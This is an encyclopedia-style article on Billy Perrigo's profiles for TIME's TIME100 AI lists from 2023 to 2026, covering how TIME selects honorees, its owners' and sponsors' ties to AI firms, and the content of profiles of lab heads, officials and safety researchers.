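# Billy Perrigo's profiles for the TIME100 AI lists

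## How the TIME100 AI list is made, and Perrigo's part in it

The TIME100 AI is a yearly list of the 100 most influential people in artificial intelligence. TIME, the American news magazine, published the first edition on 7 September 2023, about nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later editions came out on 5 September 2024, in late August 2025 and on 27 August 2026. Each entry has a profile, which is a short article or interview, usually with a byline.

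Billy Perrigo, a technology correspondent at TIME, wrote at least 35 of these profiles, one with a colleague. His subjects include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that train the most capable AI models. He also wrote about safety researchers, government officials and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Perrigo was also one of the TIME reporters who helped the magazine's editors choose the people on the lists.

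### Entries, categories and profiles

Two or three people can share an entry, so a list of 100 people often has fewer than 100 entries. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) has 97 entries, and *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) has 99. The 2024 list names exactly 100 people because Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project share an entry. *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) names more than 100 people, since it has 100 entries and Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman of Meta share one of them. *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) has 95 entries.

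TIME sorts the entries into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. Leaders are mostly heads of companies. Innovators tend to be founders, engineers and artists, while Shapers include many officials, campaigners and investors. Thinkers are mostly researchers and writers. The 2024 list has 36 Shapers and 15 Leaders.

The list's categories are loosely defined, so a person's placement in one means little. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was a Leader in 2023, a Shaper in 2024 and a Leader again in 2025, though his job didn't change. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024, appeared that year as an Innovator.

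TIME covers some people on the list at greater length. For the first list, TIME (2023) announced in-depth profiles and interviews with people including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. TIME (2024) similarly featured Perrigo's profile of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Perrigo also wrote one of the four profiles that TIME featured in 2025, on Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare.

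### Perrigo's earlier reporting

Before the first list, Perrigo was known for his stories about the low-paid labour behind large technology companies. According to Agor's *Billy Perrigo*, a biography on an events site, he broke the news that OpenAI had used outsourced Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers labelled toxic text for less than $2 an hour, and the work traumatised many of them. His article *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, about the company's content moderators, put him on the 2022 shortlist for the Orwell Prize, a British award for political writing. Details he first published in that article are the basis of a lawsuit in Kenya against Meta, Facebook's parent company.

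Perrigo has also interviewed industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In February 2023 he and his colleague Andrew R. Chow wrote TIME's cover story on generative AI, which produces text and images. By 2025 they were writing the magazine's AI newsletter, *In the Loop*. Before he profiled Altman for the list, Perrigo had already reported on OpenAI from the perspective of people at the bottom of its supply chain.

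### How TIME chooses the names

The fullest account of the method comes from TIME's editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. It has four steps:

1. Editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources.
2. They turned the recommendations into hundreds of nominations.
3. They cut the nominations down to the final list.
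4. They interviewed nearly everyone on it.

Naina Bajekal, then an executive editor, led the work. Bajekal wanted the list to include industry leaders, outsiders grappling with the ethics of AI, and innovators around the world applying it to social problems. That plan partly explains why the 2023 list has musicians and a manga author alongside the heads of the labs. Jacobs did not define influence or name any of the sources.

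In its 2024 letter to readers, TIME (2024) named Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed as the editors in charge and said the staff had also consulted people from the previous list. They wanted the "best new additions", and 91 of the people they chose had not appeared in 2023. Javed also oversaw the 2025 list. In the print issue, TIME (2025) counted only 16 honorees from earlier lists. The accompanying press release (TIME, 2025) again described months of research, with recommendations from industry leaders and dozens of experts. Javed was lead editor again in 2026.

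A person who drops off the list from one year to the next has not necessarily lost influence. In 2024, at least, the editors were explicitly looking for new people to add to the group they already had.

The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, argued that a list which starts from the recommendations of established people partly measures whom the field would like to see recognized. The list's high turnover only partly answers this criticism, since new names can still come from the same circle of recommenders. The site also objected to the breadth of the word "influential", noting that the 2026 list includes both Liang Mong Song, whose decisions at the chipmaker SMIC limit what China can manufacture, and Paris Hilton, whose remarks about AI reach a very large audience.

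### What Perrigo decided, and what he did not

TIME's project credits list Perrigo as one of 13 reporters in 2024, one of 11 in 2025 and one of 17 in 2026. They don't list him as an editor in any of those years. Editors also write for the list, as Javed did with the 2025 profile of Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, but there is no comparable sign that Perrigo did an editor's work on it.

Perrigo probably had some say in the nominations. Jacobs credited both reporters and editors with gathering recommendations in 2023, and it would be odd if TIME had left Perrigo out, since he had co-written its cover story on generative AI that year. His role in the final selection is unclear. TIME has not published who proposed or opposed each candidate, or whether reporters took part in the last round. It also has not explained whether writers chose their own subjects or were assigned them.

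Some entries closely follow Perrigo's beat. In July 2023 TIME ran a cover story for which he had travelled to the Indian state of Karnataka to interview Manu Chopra, whose start-up Karya tries to let the rural poor share in the AI boom. Two months later Chopra was on the list, with a profile by Perrigo. The 2024 list includes two officers of the Content Moderators Union, Mophat Okinyi and Kauna Malgwi, whose line of work Perrigo had covered since at least 2022. Perrigo may have suggested these names, but it is just as possible that the editors found them through TIME's own coverage or that an outside source suggested them. The overlap shows only that he could plausibly have influenced a few entries.

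### The profiles he signed

TIME's stored list pages give bylines for only the first 50 entries of each list, so the figures in the table are minimums.

| List | Leaders and Innovators | Shapers and Thinkers | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Dario and Daniela Amodei (Anthropic; written with Will Henshall), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Ted Chiang (writer), Manu Chopra (Karya) | Ian Hogarth (UK Frontier AI Taskforce) | 7 |
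| 2024 | Sundar Pichai (Google), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jonathan Ross (Groq), Victor Riparbelli (Synthesia), Aravind Srinivas (Perplexity) | Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence), Iason Gabriel (Google DeepMind), Helen Toner (formerly on OpenAI's board), Amanda Askell (Anthropic), Chris Olah (Anthropic) | 13 |
| 2025 | Matthew Prince (Cloudflare), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Alex Blania (Tools for Humanity), Mike Krieger (Anthropic) | None among the first three Shapers | 5 |
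| 2026 | Elon Musk (SpaceX), Dario and Daniela Amodei (Anthropic), Arvind Raman (US Center for AI Standards and Innovation), Jeff Bezos (Amazon, Prometheus), Josh Payne (Nscale), Larry Ellison (Oracle), Ali Ghodsi (Databricks), Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie (Ricursive Intelligence), Andrew Feldman (Cerebras) | Pat Grady and Alfred Lin (Sequoia Capital) | 10 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the first 50 entries cover different categories in different years. They always include all the Leaders and Innovators, but the rest are the first three Shapers in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and the first ten Thinkers in 2024. Perrigo wrote five of those ten Thinkers profiles, so the 2024 figure looks high partly because TIME listed Thinkers third that year.

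In the Leaders and Innovators categories alone, he signed 6 profiles in 2023, 8 in 2024, 5 in 2025 and 9 in 2026, a much steadier output. Bylines for the Thinkers category are missing in every year but 2024. This makes it harder to study his treatment of AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, because TIME placed most of the safety researchers among the Thinkers in 2024. If he wrote close to half of the Thinkers profiles in the other three years too, his real totals are a good deal higher.

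Perrigo always shared the list with other writers. Of the first 50 entries in 2023, Chow signed 16, more than twice as many as Perrigo, and in 2025 Harry Booth signed 12. But in 2024 and 2026, nobody signed more than Perrigo. TIME also reassigned its best-known subjects. Musk's profile had a different writer in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and Tharin Pillay took over Hassabis's in 2024.

Perrigo returned to OpenAI and Anthropic more than to other companies. He profiled OpenAI's Altman three years in a row. The list page gives no byline for the 2026 entry that Altman shares with Greg Brockman and Mark Chen. People from Anthropic are the subjects of 6 of Perrigo's 35 profiles, with at least one in each of the four years.

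### Owners, partners and sponsors

Jacobs wrote in 2023 that TIME's owners and co-chairs, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, as had Salesforce, the business-software company Marc Benioff runs. Jacobs added that TIME had disclosed these investments "where relevant". TIME therefore decides when the investments are relevant, and readers have to check each profile for a disclosure. Jacobs mentions neither the Benioffs nor Salesforce in the letters for 2024 and for the 2025 print issue.

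Salesforce had an AI executive on each of the first three lists. Clara Shih, who ran Salesforce AI, appeared in 2023, the chief scientist Silvio Savarese in 2024, and Adam Evans, the general manager of Salesforce AI, in 2025. Perrigo wrote none of the three profiles. They were written by Issie Lapowsky, Katharine Gammon and Gabriela Riccardi, who was also an editor of the 2025 list. Salesforce is a large company with a real AI business, so any one of these choices is easy to defend. But because the lists included three different Salesforce executives in three years, TIME should plainly state its ownership beside each name.

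TIME also has business deals with AI companies. In its 2024 letter, TIME acknowledged that media companies, itself included, were forming partnerships with leading AI firms, but it did not name any partners. In the 2025 letter, it credited partnerships with companies "like OpenAI" with making the magazine one of the most cited sources on platforms such as ChatGPT. It also announced AI audio briefings made with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. These deals affect Perrigo's work more directly than the Salesforce entries do, since the same edition carries his profile of Altman. Someone who reaches that profile through a search engine would not see the OpenAI partnership mentioned in the editor's letter at the front of the magazine.

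TIME's most specific disclosure, in the 2024 credits, concerns Booth and Pillay, not Perrigo. TIME noted that the two had joined the magazine through the Tarbell fellowship, a programme for early-career journalists. Most of the programme's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is also a major funder of AI safety research. TIME stated that it keeps its editorial independence from both organisations. Open Philanthropy's president, Cari Tuna, was on the list, and TIME published her profile under the byline "TIME Staff". Booth and Pillay together signed 19 of the first 50 profiles that year, including the one on Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic. The disclosure is missing from the 2025 and 2026 credits, where both writers appear again, possibly because their fellowships had ended.

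TIME holds a dinner in San Francisco for the list, and in 2025 it named the consultancy Cognizant and the chipmaker Qualcomm among the dinner's partners. The chief executives of both companies, Ravi Kumar S and Cristiano Amon, were on that year's list, profiled by writers other than Perrigo. The State of AI reported that Deloitte was the premier sponsor of the 2026 list, with Booking.com and Cognizant as signature partners. The site said it had seen no evidence that sponsors influence the selection, but it criticized TIME for building an events business on bringing the industry together and using the list to supply the guests.

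## The 2023 list: lab heads, a government adviser and critics of the industry

TIME's coverage of AI had grown steadily more alarmed in the months before the first list. Jacobs reviewed that coverage in his letter to readers. In February 2023, Chow and Perrigo called generative AI "the most important technological breakthrough since social media" in a cover story. In March, TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. The essay led to questions about AI policy at a White House press briefing. In May, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within days, TIME published a cover story online about whether AI could end humanity.

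Jacobs described the 100 people as "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind the technology, which doesn't imply that they use their power well. TIME's chief executive, Jessica Sibley, treated the list as something closer to an award. In the press release from TIME (2023), issued the same day, she said it recognized people leading AI innovation, including those who promote equity in AI. TIME also announced a series of events on women in AI, with talks at Dreamforce (Salesforce's annual conference) and a dinner with Meta as presenting partner.

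TIME counted 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders on the list, and 41 women and nonbinary people, with some people in both groups. The 43 include not only heads of large companies but also Pelonomi Moiloa of Lelapa AI and Kate Kallot of Amini, two start-ups that work on AI for Africa. Of the 97 entries, 24 are Leaders, and almost all of them run a company, hold a senior post at one or invest in companies. The critics and most of the safety researchers are further down the list, among the Shapers and Thinkers.

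### The heads of the three labs

Perrigo wrote the first three entries under Leaders, which cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in that order. He wrote one of them with his colleague Will Henshall.

Dario and Daniela Amodei, the brother and sister who run Anthropic, had left OpenAI with five colleagues to found the company in 2021. In the profile from TIME (2023), Henshall and Perrigo call the pair "diplomatic" about why they left, but report that they suggested they had a different vision for AI safety. The profile concentrates on two lines of research at Anthropic:

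- **Interpretability** is the attempt to see what happens inside an AI system. Henshall and Perrigo compare it to a brain scan, because a model's text output may give a false picture of how the model reached its answer.
- **Constitutional AI** is Anthropic's method of alignment, which means making a system pursue the aims its makers intend. The company writes down a set of principles and trains the model to judge and revise its own answers by them.

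Dario Amodei hoped that Anthropic's existence would cause other organizations "to become more like us", and called this part of the company's "theory of change". The obvious objection is that Anthropic can only influence its rivals by competing with them, and competition gives every company a reason to hurry. Henshall and Perrigo give evidence for this objection when they call Anthropic's chatbot, Claude 2, a close competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4. They write only that the Amodeis "believe" their approach is safer, and do not endorse the belief.

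Amodei later argued that the theory had worked. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security and deployment measures as a model becomes more dangerous. He said the other companies followed within a few months. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but the dates mostly support him. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Still, OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs without Anthropic's example.

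Henshall, Perrigo and colleagues (2023) wrote in the profile that the Amodeis were "notably less outspoken than other AI luminaries" about the good that AI could do. That description soon went out of date, because in October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on that subject.

Altman and Hassabis were familiar subjects for Perrigo by September, because TIME had published a longer piece on each that year. The remarks quoted here come from those pieces and other interviews, not from the list entries.

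Perrigo and Edward Felsenthal, a former editor-in-chief of TIME, wrote the magazine's June cover story on Altman, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Is Pushing Past Doubts on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They noted that Altman had become known for emphasizing the risks of AI but was "at his most animated" on its possibilities, such as an interface like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, where people create a simulated world by voice. Altman told Felsenthal that he was "very optimistic, and prepared for things to go super wrong at any point". He had also signed the extinction statement, and Jacobs called him "perhaps the most powerful person in AI today". Ten weeks after the list came out, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he was back within days. Perrigo then helped Bajekal (2023) profile him again in *CEO of the Year 2023*.

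Hassabis sounded more guarded than Altman. TIME's January profile of him was headlined *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). He showed TIME around DeepMind's new London headquarters, which he called a "cathedral to knowledge", and said the company had wanted to keep humanity at the centre of its work.

When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, he obtained a pledge that nobody would use its AI for military purposes or weapons. Ten years later, Perrigo wrote in the introduction to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that the "pledge is no more". Google was by then selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for a chance at his life's goal, building AI with the full range of human abilities. The question is harder than anything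 in the surviving text of the Amodei profile, and Perrigo had ten years of evidence to draw on when he asked it.

### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

Perrigo's most sceptical profile in 2023 was of Ian Hogarth, a government adviser who had invested in more than 50 AI companies. In April 2023 Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* that the corporate race toward "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy the human race. Two months later the British government put him in charge of its new AI safety body, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had a budget of £100 million. The job was unpaid, and Hogarth agreed to sell his stakes in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

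Hogarth told Perrigo that the Taskforce would start with near-term risks. His first example was coding tools, which companies were spending heavily to make more capable and which could also help people develop cyberattacks. Another was biosecurity, because AI might make dangerous pathogens easier to design.

In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), Perrigo raises two doubts. The first is about money. OpenAI had raised $300 million in a funding round in April 2023, and Google had spent $39.5 billion on research and development in 2022. Hogarth conceded that Britain could not compete in training the largest models when "people are spending $100 million just on a single training run". But he argued that safety research is far cheaper, so a government could still make a real contribution with its budget.

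The second doubt was about access. Outside researchers cannot do the same work as a company's own staff without access to its models, which the companies guard closely. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access". Two months later, Perrigo asked what kind of access the government had secured, if any, and Hogarth declined to say.

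Hogarth also called the £100 million the largest investment any state had made in AI safety. Perrigo attributes this claim to him and does not test it. The UK government's notice of the appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, describes a wider role for the taskforce, which was to lead safety research and also help Britain seize the "extraordinary opportunities" of the technology. Counting the whole sum as safety spending was therefore generous at the outset.

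The body became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted the summit that Perrigo mentions, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute received some of the promised access within a year of Perrigo's question. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it had given the institute its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release.

### Three people with other worries

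Perrigo's remaining subjects that year, Delangue, Chiang and Chopra, were all worried about AI, but losing control of it was not their main fear. Clément Delangue's company, Hugging Face, runs a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. In a short interview for TIME, Perrigo put to him the argument against sharing, that advanced AI is dangerous and a few large companies are easier to control closely than many small ones. Delangue replied that the biggest risk is "to have power and understanding concentrated in the hands of a few". He said that companies exist to make a profit and that regulators cannot regulate what they cannot inspect.

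This is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't address misuse. Perrigo wrote in his introduction that open models would also reach people who wanted to abuse them, and a developer can't take back a model once somebody has downloaded it. Delangue came closest to an answer when he said developers can use Hugging Face to share a model with a limited group, such as researchers. The published interview, which TIME condensed, has no follow-up question about misuse. By September 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than a million models.

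The introduction also discloses that Salesforce, Marc Benioff's company, had invested in Hugging Face. TIME had promised to declare its owners' interests where relevant, and did so here.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang was also one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. In the *New Yorker* he had compared ChatGPT to "a blurry jpeg of the web", meaning that it stores a copy of its source material that loses detail and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. In another essay he argued that AI would widen inequality and weaken workers unless the structure of the economy changed.

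Chiang spent much of his interview with Perrigo on the word "hallucination", which people in the field use when a language model produces something false. He objected that only a mind with senses can hallucinate. He preferred "confabulation", the word for when a person unknowingly invents something to fill a gap in their memory. A listener who hears "hallucination" might expect engineers to be able to fix the problem, because the word describes a fault in a system that otherwise perceives the world correctly. Chiang doubted that anyone could remove the false answers and keep the true ones, because he did not think "fundamentally different processes" produced them.

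He dismissed the fears behind the extinction statement. He told TIME that a computer making itself smarter until it is superintelligent is "a really interesting story idea", but that hearing people discuss it as something that will really happen is "just jarring". Perrigo did not challenge this and leaned the same way in his own voice, writing of "unlikely tales spun by technologists" and stating flatly that AI tools have no sentience. Yet a few entries away he had treated the Amodeis' safety work as a serious response to a real problem. Perrigo tended to write each profile from close to its subject's point of view, so it is hard to tell his own opinion on AI risk from any one of them.

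Perrigo had known Manu Chopra's work for longer. For the July cover story, *AI By the People, For the People* (Perrigo, 2023), he watched a 30-year-old woman named Chandrika use Karya's app in a village in Karnataka to play back recordings of herself speaking her mother tongue. Companies buy such recordings to train AI systems in Indian languages.

The list profile, which is much shorter, explains why Chopra founded Karya. In 2017, aged 21, he visited a data company in Mumbai and found about 30 men at laptops in a hot, dusty room, earning $0.40 an hour for data worth at least ten times as much. Karya pays at least $5 an hour, which Perrigo puts at around 20 times the Indian minimum wage. It also pays workers again each time a company licenses their data. Those figures imply a minimum wage of about $0.25 an hour, so the men in Mumbai were probably earning more than the law required, and enforcing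 it would not have helped them.

"Wealth is power," Chopra told TIME, and Karya aimed to redistribute it. He also called this the quickest way to move millions of people out of poverty, if done right. Perrigo does not examine that claim, though it depends on how many hours of work AI companies will buy, for which the profile has no figure. Karya has at least kept up its rates. NDTV (2026) reported that it was paying villagers 450 rupees an hour, still about $5.

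### Two camps on one list

The people on the 2023 list who worried about AI fell roughly into two groups. Some feared that humans would lose control of very capable systems. Others worked on harms AI was already causing, or doubted that the technology was as powerful as its makers claimed.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, was the most prominent member of the first camp. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In his profile, TIME (2023) reports that he had always thought the brain was superior to the machines he was building, until a "slow eureka moment" that February. He came to believe that "the digital intelligence we've got now may be better than the brain already", and that it was inferior only in size. If he was right, companies are removing that last human advantage by building larger models.

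Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, shared the fear but had become more hopeful. *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), a notice from CHAI, the research centre he founded, quotes his profile. Russell thought that warnings from leading scientists had made governments willing to act. One of those warnings was a March letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Dan Hendrycks was also on the list, as a Shaper. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement.

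The second camp included Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's team on the ethics of AI. In *Margaret Mitchell*, Perrigo summarizes their paper's argument that systems like ChatGPT are little more than high-powered autocomplete and often entrench social inequality. By his account, Google fired both women in the dispute that followed, though the company has maintained that Gebru resigned. The list also included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who had become known for showing that many AI products do not do what their sellers promise.

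The camps disagreed about what a language model is. One saw an early form of an intelligence better than the brain, and wanted to slow the largest projects down because a few more years of growth could be catastrophic. The other saw autocomplete, and argued that talk of extinction flattered the companies and distracted regulators from discrimination and low pay. The dispute was already public. When the pause letter appeared in March, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-author Emily Bender published a reply accusing its backers of dwelling on imaginary future harms and ignoring real ones. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark, had organized the letter. One sentence in TIME's press release lists Tegmark with Bender and Gebru among people who work on "AI ethics, bias and safety", without mentioning that they were opponents.

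The list's format had much the same effect, because each person has a separate profile and a reader reads Hinton's view and Gebru's without either answering the other. Perrigo's interview with Delangue is an exception, because Perrigo asked Delangue, who supports open AI, to respond to the safety argument against it.

Perrigo's seven entries cover both camps. The lab heads and Hogarth had all spoken of catastrophic risk, while Chiang and Chopra were concerned with workers and inequality. Delangue fits neither camp well. Perrigo is not confirmed to have written the profiles of the best-known people in these camps (Hinton, Russell, Hendrycks, Gebru, Mitchell, and Narayanan and Kapoor). He did write a tribute to Mitchell, but for the 2023 TIME100, the magazine's general list of influential people, which came out months before the AI list.

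### The missing names

Complaints about omissions centred on two researchers, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Andrej Karpathy. Schmidhuber helped invent long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that technology companies later used widely for speech recognition and translation. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, had led Tesla's computer vision work for self-driving, and had a large following for his online lessons on neural networks.

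TIME's stated aim of including people from outside the companies is a reasonable defence for leaving out Karpathy. He was back at OpenAI in September 2023, and the list already had at least three people from each of the leading labs, including Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever from OpenAI. A fourth would have taken a place from someone like Chopra. The defence is weaker because TIME also included several technology investors.

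That does not explain why TIME left out Schmidhuber, who has spent most of his career at research institutes. TIME included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so it was not excluding pioneers as a group. Schmidhuber has argued for years that these three get credit for ideas that he and others published first, so his supporters saw his omission as taking a side. The more likely reason is that Hinton and Bengio were at the centre of the 2023 argument about risk and Schmidhuber was not, which matters more for a list of who has power now than for a history of the field. Karpathy left OpenAI in February 2024, and TIME put him on the list that September.

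## The 2024 list: safety researchers and the largest technology companies

On 17 November 2023, between the first list and the second, four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had "not been consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, pressed for his return, as did other investors and most of the staff, and he returned to the job five days later. Three of the four directors then gave up their seats. By the following summer, several of OpenAI's senior safety researchers had also left, and some of them had complained publicly about the company.

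Jacobs recounted these events in his letter for the 2024 edition and wrote in TIME that "safety concerns animate many of the individuals" on the list. He also wrote that start-up labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dominated 2023 but depended on a few giant companies for money and computing power, and that those companies now had "outsize influence". The list fits both observations. It included Beth Barnes, whose organisation METR tests what AI models can do, and Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, as well as the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. TIME's press release blurred the distinction between these groups by counting Rohit Prasad, who was in charge of artificial general intelligence at Amazon, among people focused on "AI ethics, bias, and safety".

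Perrigo wrote about both groups. His byline appears on 13 profiles on the list page, and he also wrote the profile of Dario Amodei, whom TIME placed among the Shapers.

### Two of the directors who dismissed Altman

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. He voted to dismiss Altman, reportedly reversed his vote under pressure from colleagues, and left the company in May 2024. He and Jan Leike had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to keep AI systems under human control if they became more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike, who resigned the same month as Sutskever, wrote that the team had struggled to get it. Harry Booth reports in TIME's *Jan Leike* that OpenAI has since disbanded the team.

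In TIME's *Ilya Sutskever* (2024), Perrigo links Sutskever's exit from OpenAI to those of colleagues who criticized its safety culture. Sutskever had praised the company's leaders and said he believed they would build artificial general intelligence safely. He came closest to criticism when he said his new company, Safe Superintelligence, would avoid getting "stuck in a competitive rat race". Perrigo takes this as a reference to OpenAI, which is a fair guess. Sutskever declined to be interviewed, and a spokesperson said he was in "Monk Mode". The profile therefore can't explain why he voted against Altman or, beyond the reported pressure, why he changed his mind.

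Safe Superintelligence aims to build AI more capable than people without competing in the market along the way. Sutskever said in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* that he meant "safe like nuclear safety". He was distinguishing preventing disasters from "trust and safety", the usual name for content moderation at internet companies.

Perrigo was unimpressed by the plan. He pointed out that this was at least the third company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, that insiders had founded to build such systems more safely than their rivals, and that "with each new entrant, the race has only accelerated". This was the bluntest judgement in his 2024 profiles. He could have added that the company's investors would presumably want a return, since it had announced raising $1 billion from them the day before the list came out. AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026) names Sutskever as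 the company's chief executive and describes its work much as he did in 2024.

Helen Toner, an expert on AI policy at Georgetown University, also voted to dismiss Altman. Perrigo's *Helen Toner* reports her allegations, made six months later, that Altman had concealed possible conflicts of interest over OpenAI's start-up fund, given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and lied to other directors in an attempt to push her out. Perrigo also includes a reply from two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who rejected her claims and said that an independent review had found no improper conduct. OpenAI's published summary of the review gave a narrower finding, that the old board had acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

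Toner concluded that AI companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. She and Tasha McCauley, another former director, wrote in the *Economist* that self-regulation "will end up unenforceable" without external oversight, especially when profits are immense. The crisis is good evidence for this, since OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive but couldn't keep him out for a week once the employees' shares were at risk.

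The directors may also have been to blame, because they refused to explain themselves. Perrigo writes that the "information vacuum" helped Altman's allies. The directors might have kept more support if they had published their reasons, but the staff would still have stood to lose a great deal of money, so Toner's explanation seems stronger.

Toner told Perrigo that officials were asking for her advice more than ever, and that lobbyists were working against regulation even as their companies claimed to welcome it. She wanted governments to try different rules and adjust them as they learned what worked, but she didn't endorse any particular law. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and its author, Scott Wiener, was on the same list. Perrigo doesn't mention the bill, which would have been an obvious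 test of how much regulation Toner wanted. The governor vetoed the bill later that month. Toner is now interim executive director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*.

### Three researchers inside the labs

Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training, leads the team at Anthropic that shapes the character of its chatbot, Claude. The team uses a variant of Constitutional AI in which the written principles are character traits. The model ranks several of its own answers by how well they fit the traits, and further training makes answers like the highly ranked ones more likely. Askell wanted Claude to admit when it was unsure and to discuss ideas without bias, but also to avoid false balance on settled matters such as climate change.

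Perrigo writes in TIME's *Amanda Askell* (2024) that, most importantly, Askell had engineered Claude to tell people it has no feelings, memory or self-awareness. This was too simple even then, since Anthropic said in June 2024 that its character training had presented machine sentience to Claude as a difficult and unsettled question. Anthropic now describes the character it wants Claude to have in a long public document, Claude's constitution, which also leaves the question open.

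The profile's main subject is whether a chatbot should seem human. Critics worry that a human-like manner encourages unhealthy attachments and misleads people about how the technology works. Askell was more worried about a robotic manner, because people might treat the machine "as this authority". She thought a more human-like Claude could signal that it makes mistakes, so users would be less likely to take its answers at face value. Perrigo says she is "betting" on this. The word is apt, since he gives no evidence that people check a human-like chatbot's answers more carefully, and they may well check them less.

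Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, had just recommended nearly the opposite. In April 2024 he and his co-authors published *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024), a 274-page paper on agents, the industry's term for AI assistants that can act for their users. They imagined millions of agents dealing with one another on people's behalf. Gabriel asks whose interests an agent should serve when those of the user, the company and society conflict. He also asks what it may do on its own, what needs a person's approval, and what it should never do.

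Perrigo lists several of the paper's recommendations in TIME's *Iason Gabriel* (2024):

- Companies should avoid making agents too human-like.
- Agents should always disclose that they are AIs.
- Companies should not exploit the trust of users who share personal data.

Gabriel and Askell both want to prevent misplaced trust but disagree on whether a human-like manner increases it. Perrigo wrote both profiles for the same list but didn't ask either about the other's view.

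Perrigo calls the paper perhaps the most comprehensive study of the subject from inside a leading AI company. Gabriel told him it would influence Google's products and the rules for them. Perrigo responds that Google's founders warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers, and that Google now makes most of its money from advertising. Google's dispute with Gebru and Mitchell over their warnings about language models is a closer precedent. Perrigo had written about it a year earlier but leaves it out here.

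Agents were still mostly a prediction in September 2024. By the following March, Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants* (2025) listed several Google products that could act for a user. In 2026, agents are in everyday use.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, works on interpretability. Perrigo (2024), in *Chris Olah*, explains the problem using the example of a neural network that recognizes cats. The network can tell a whisker from a tail, but anyone who looks inside finds only numbers being multiplied, with no readable code for either. Examining individual artificial neurons doesn't help much, because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. Anthropic's examples, quoted in an earlier TIME report, were semicolons in computer code, burritos and the Golden Gate Bridge.

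Olah's team therefore looked for groups of neurons that activate together in response to a single concept. In May 2024 the researchers reported finding millions of these patterns, called features, in Claude Sonnet. They could also change the model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down. When they amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude brought up the bridge in response to almost any question, according to Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*. Other features corresponded to bias and scam emails.

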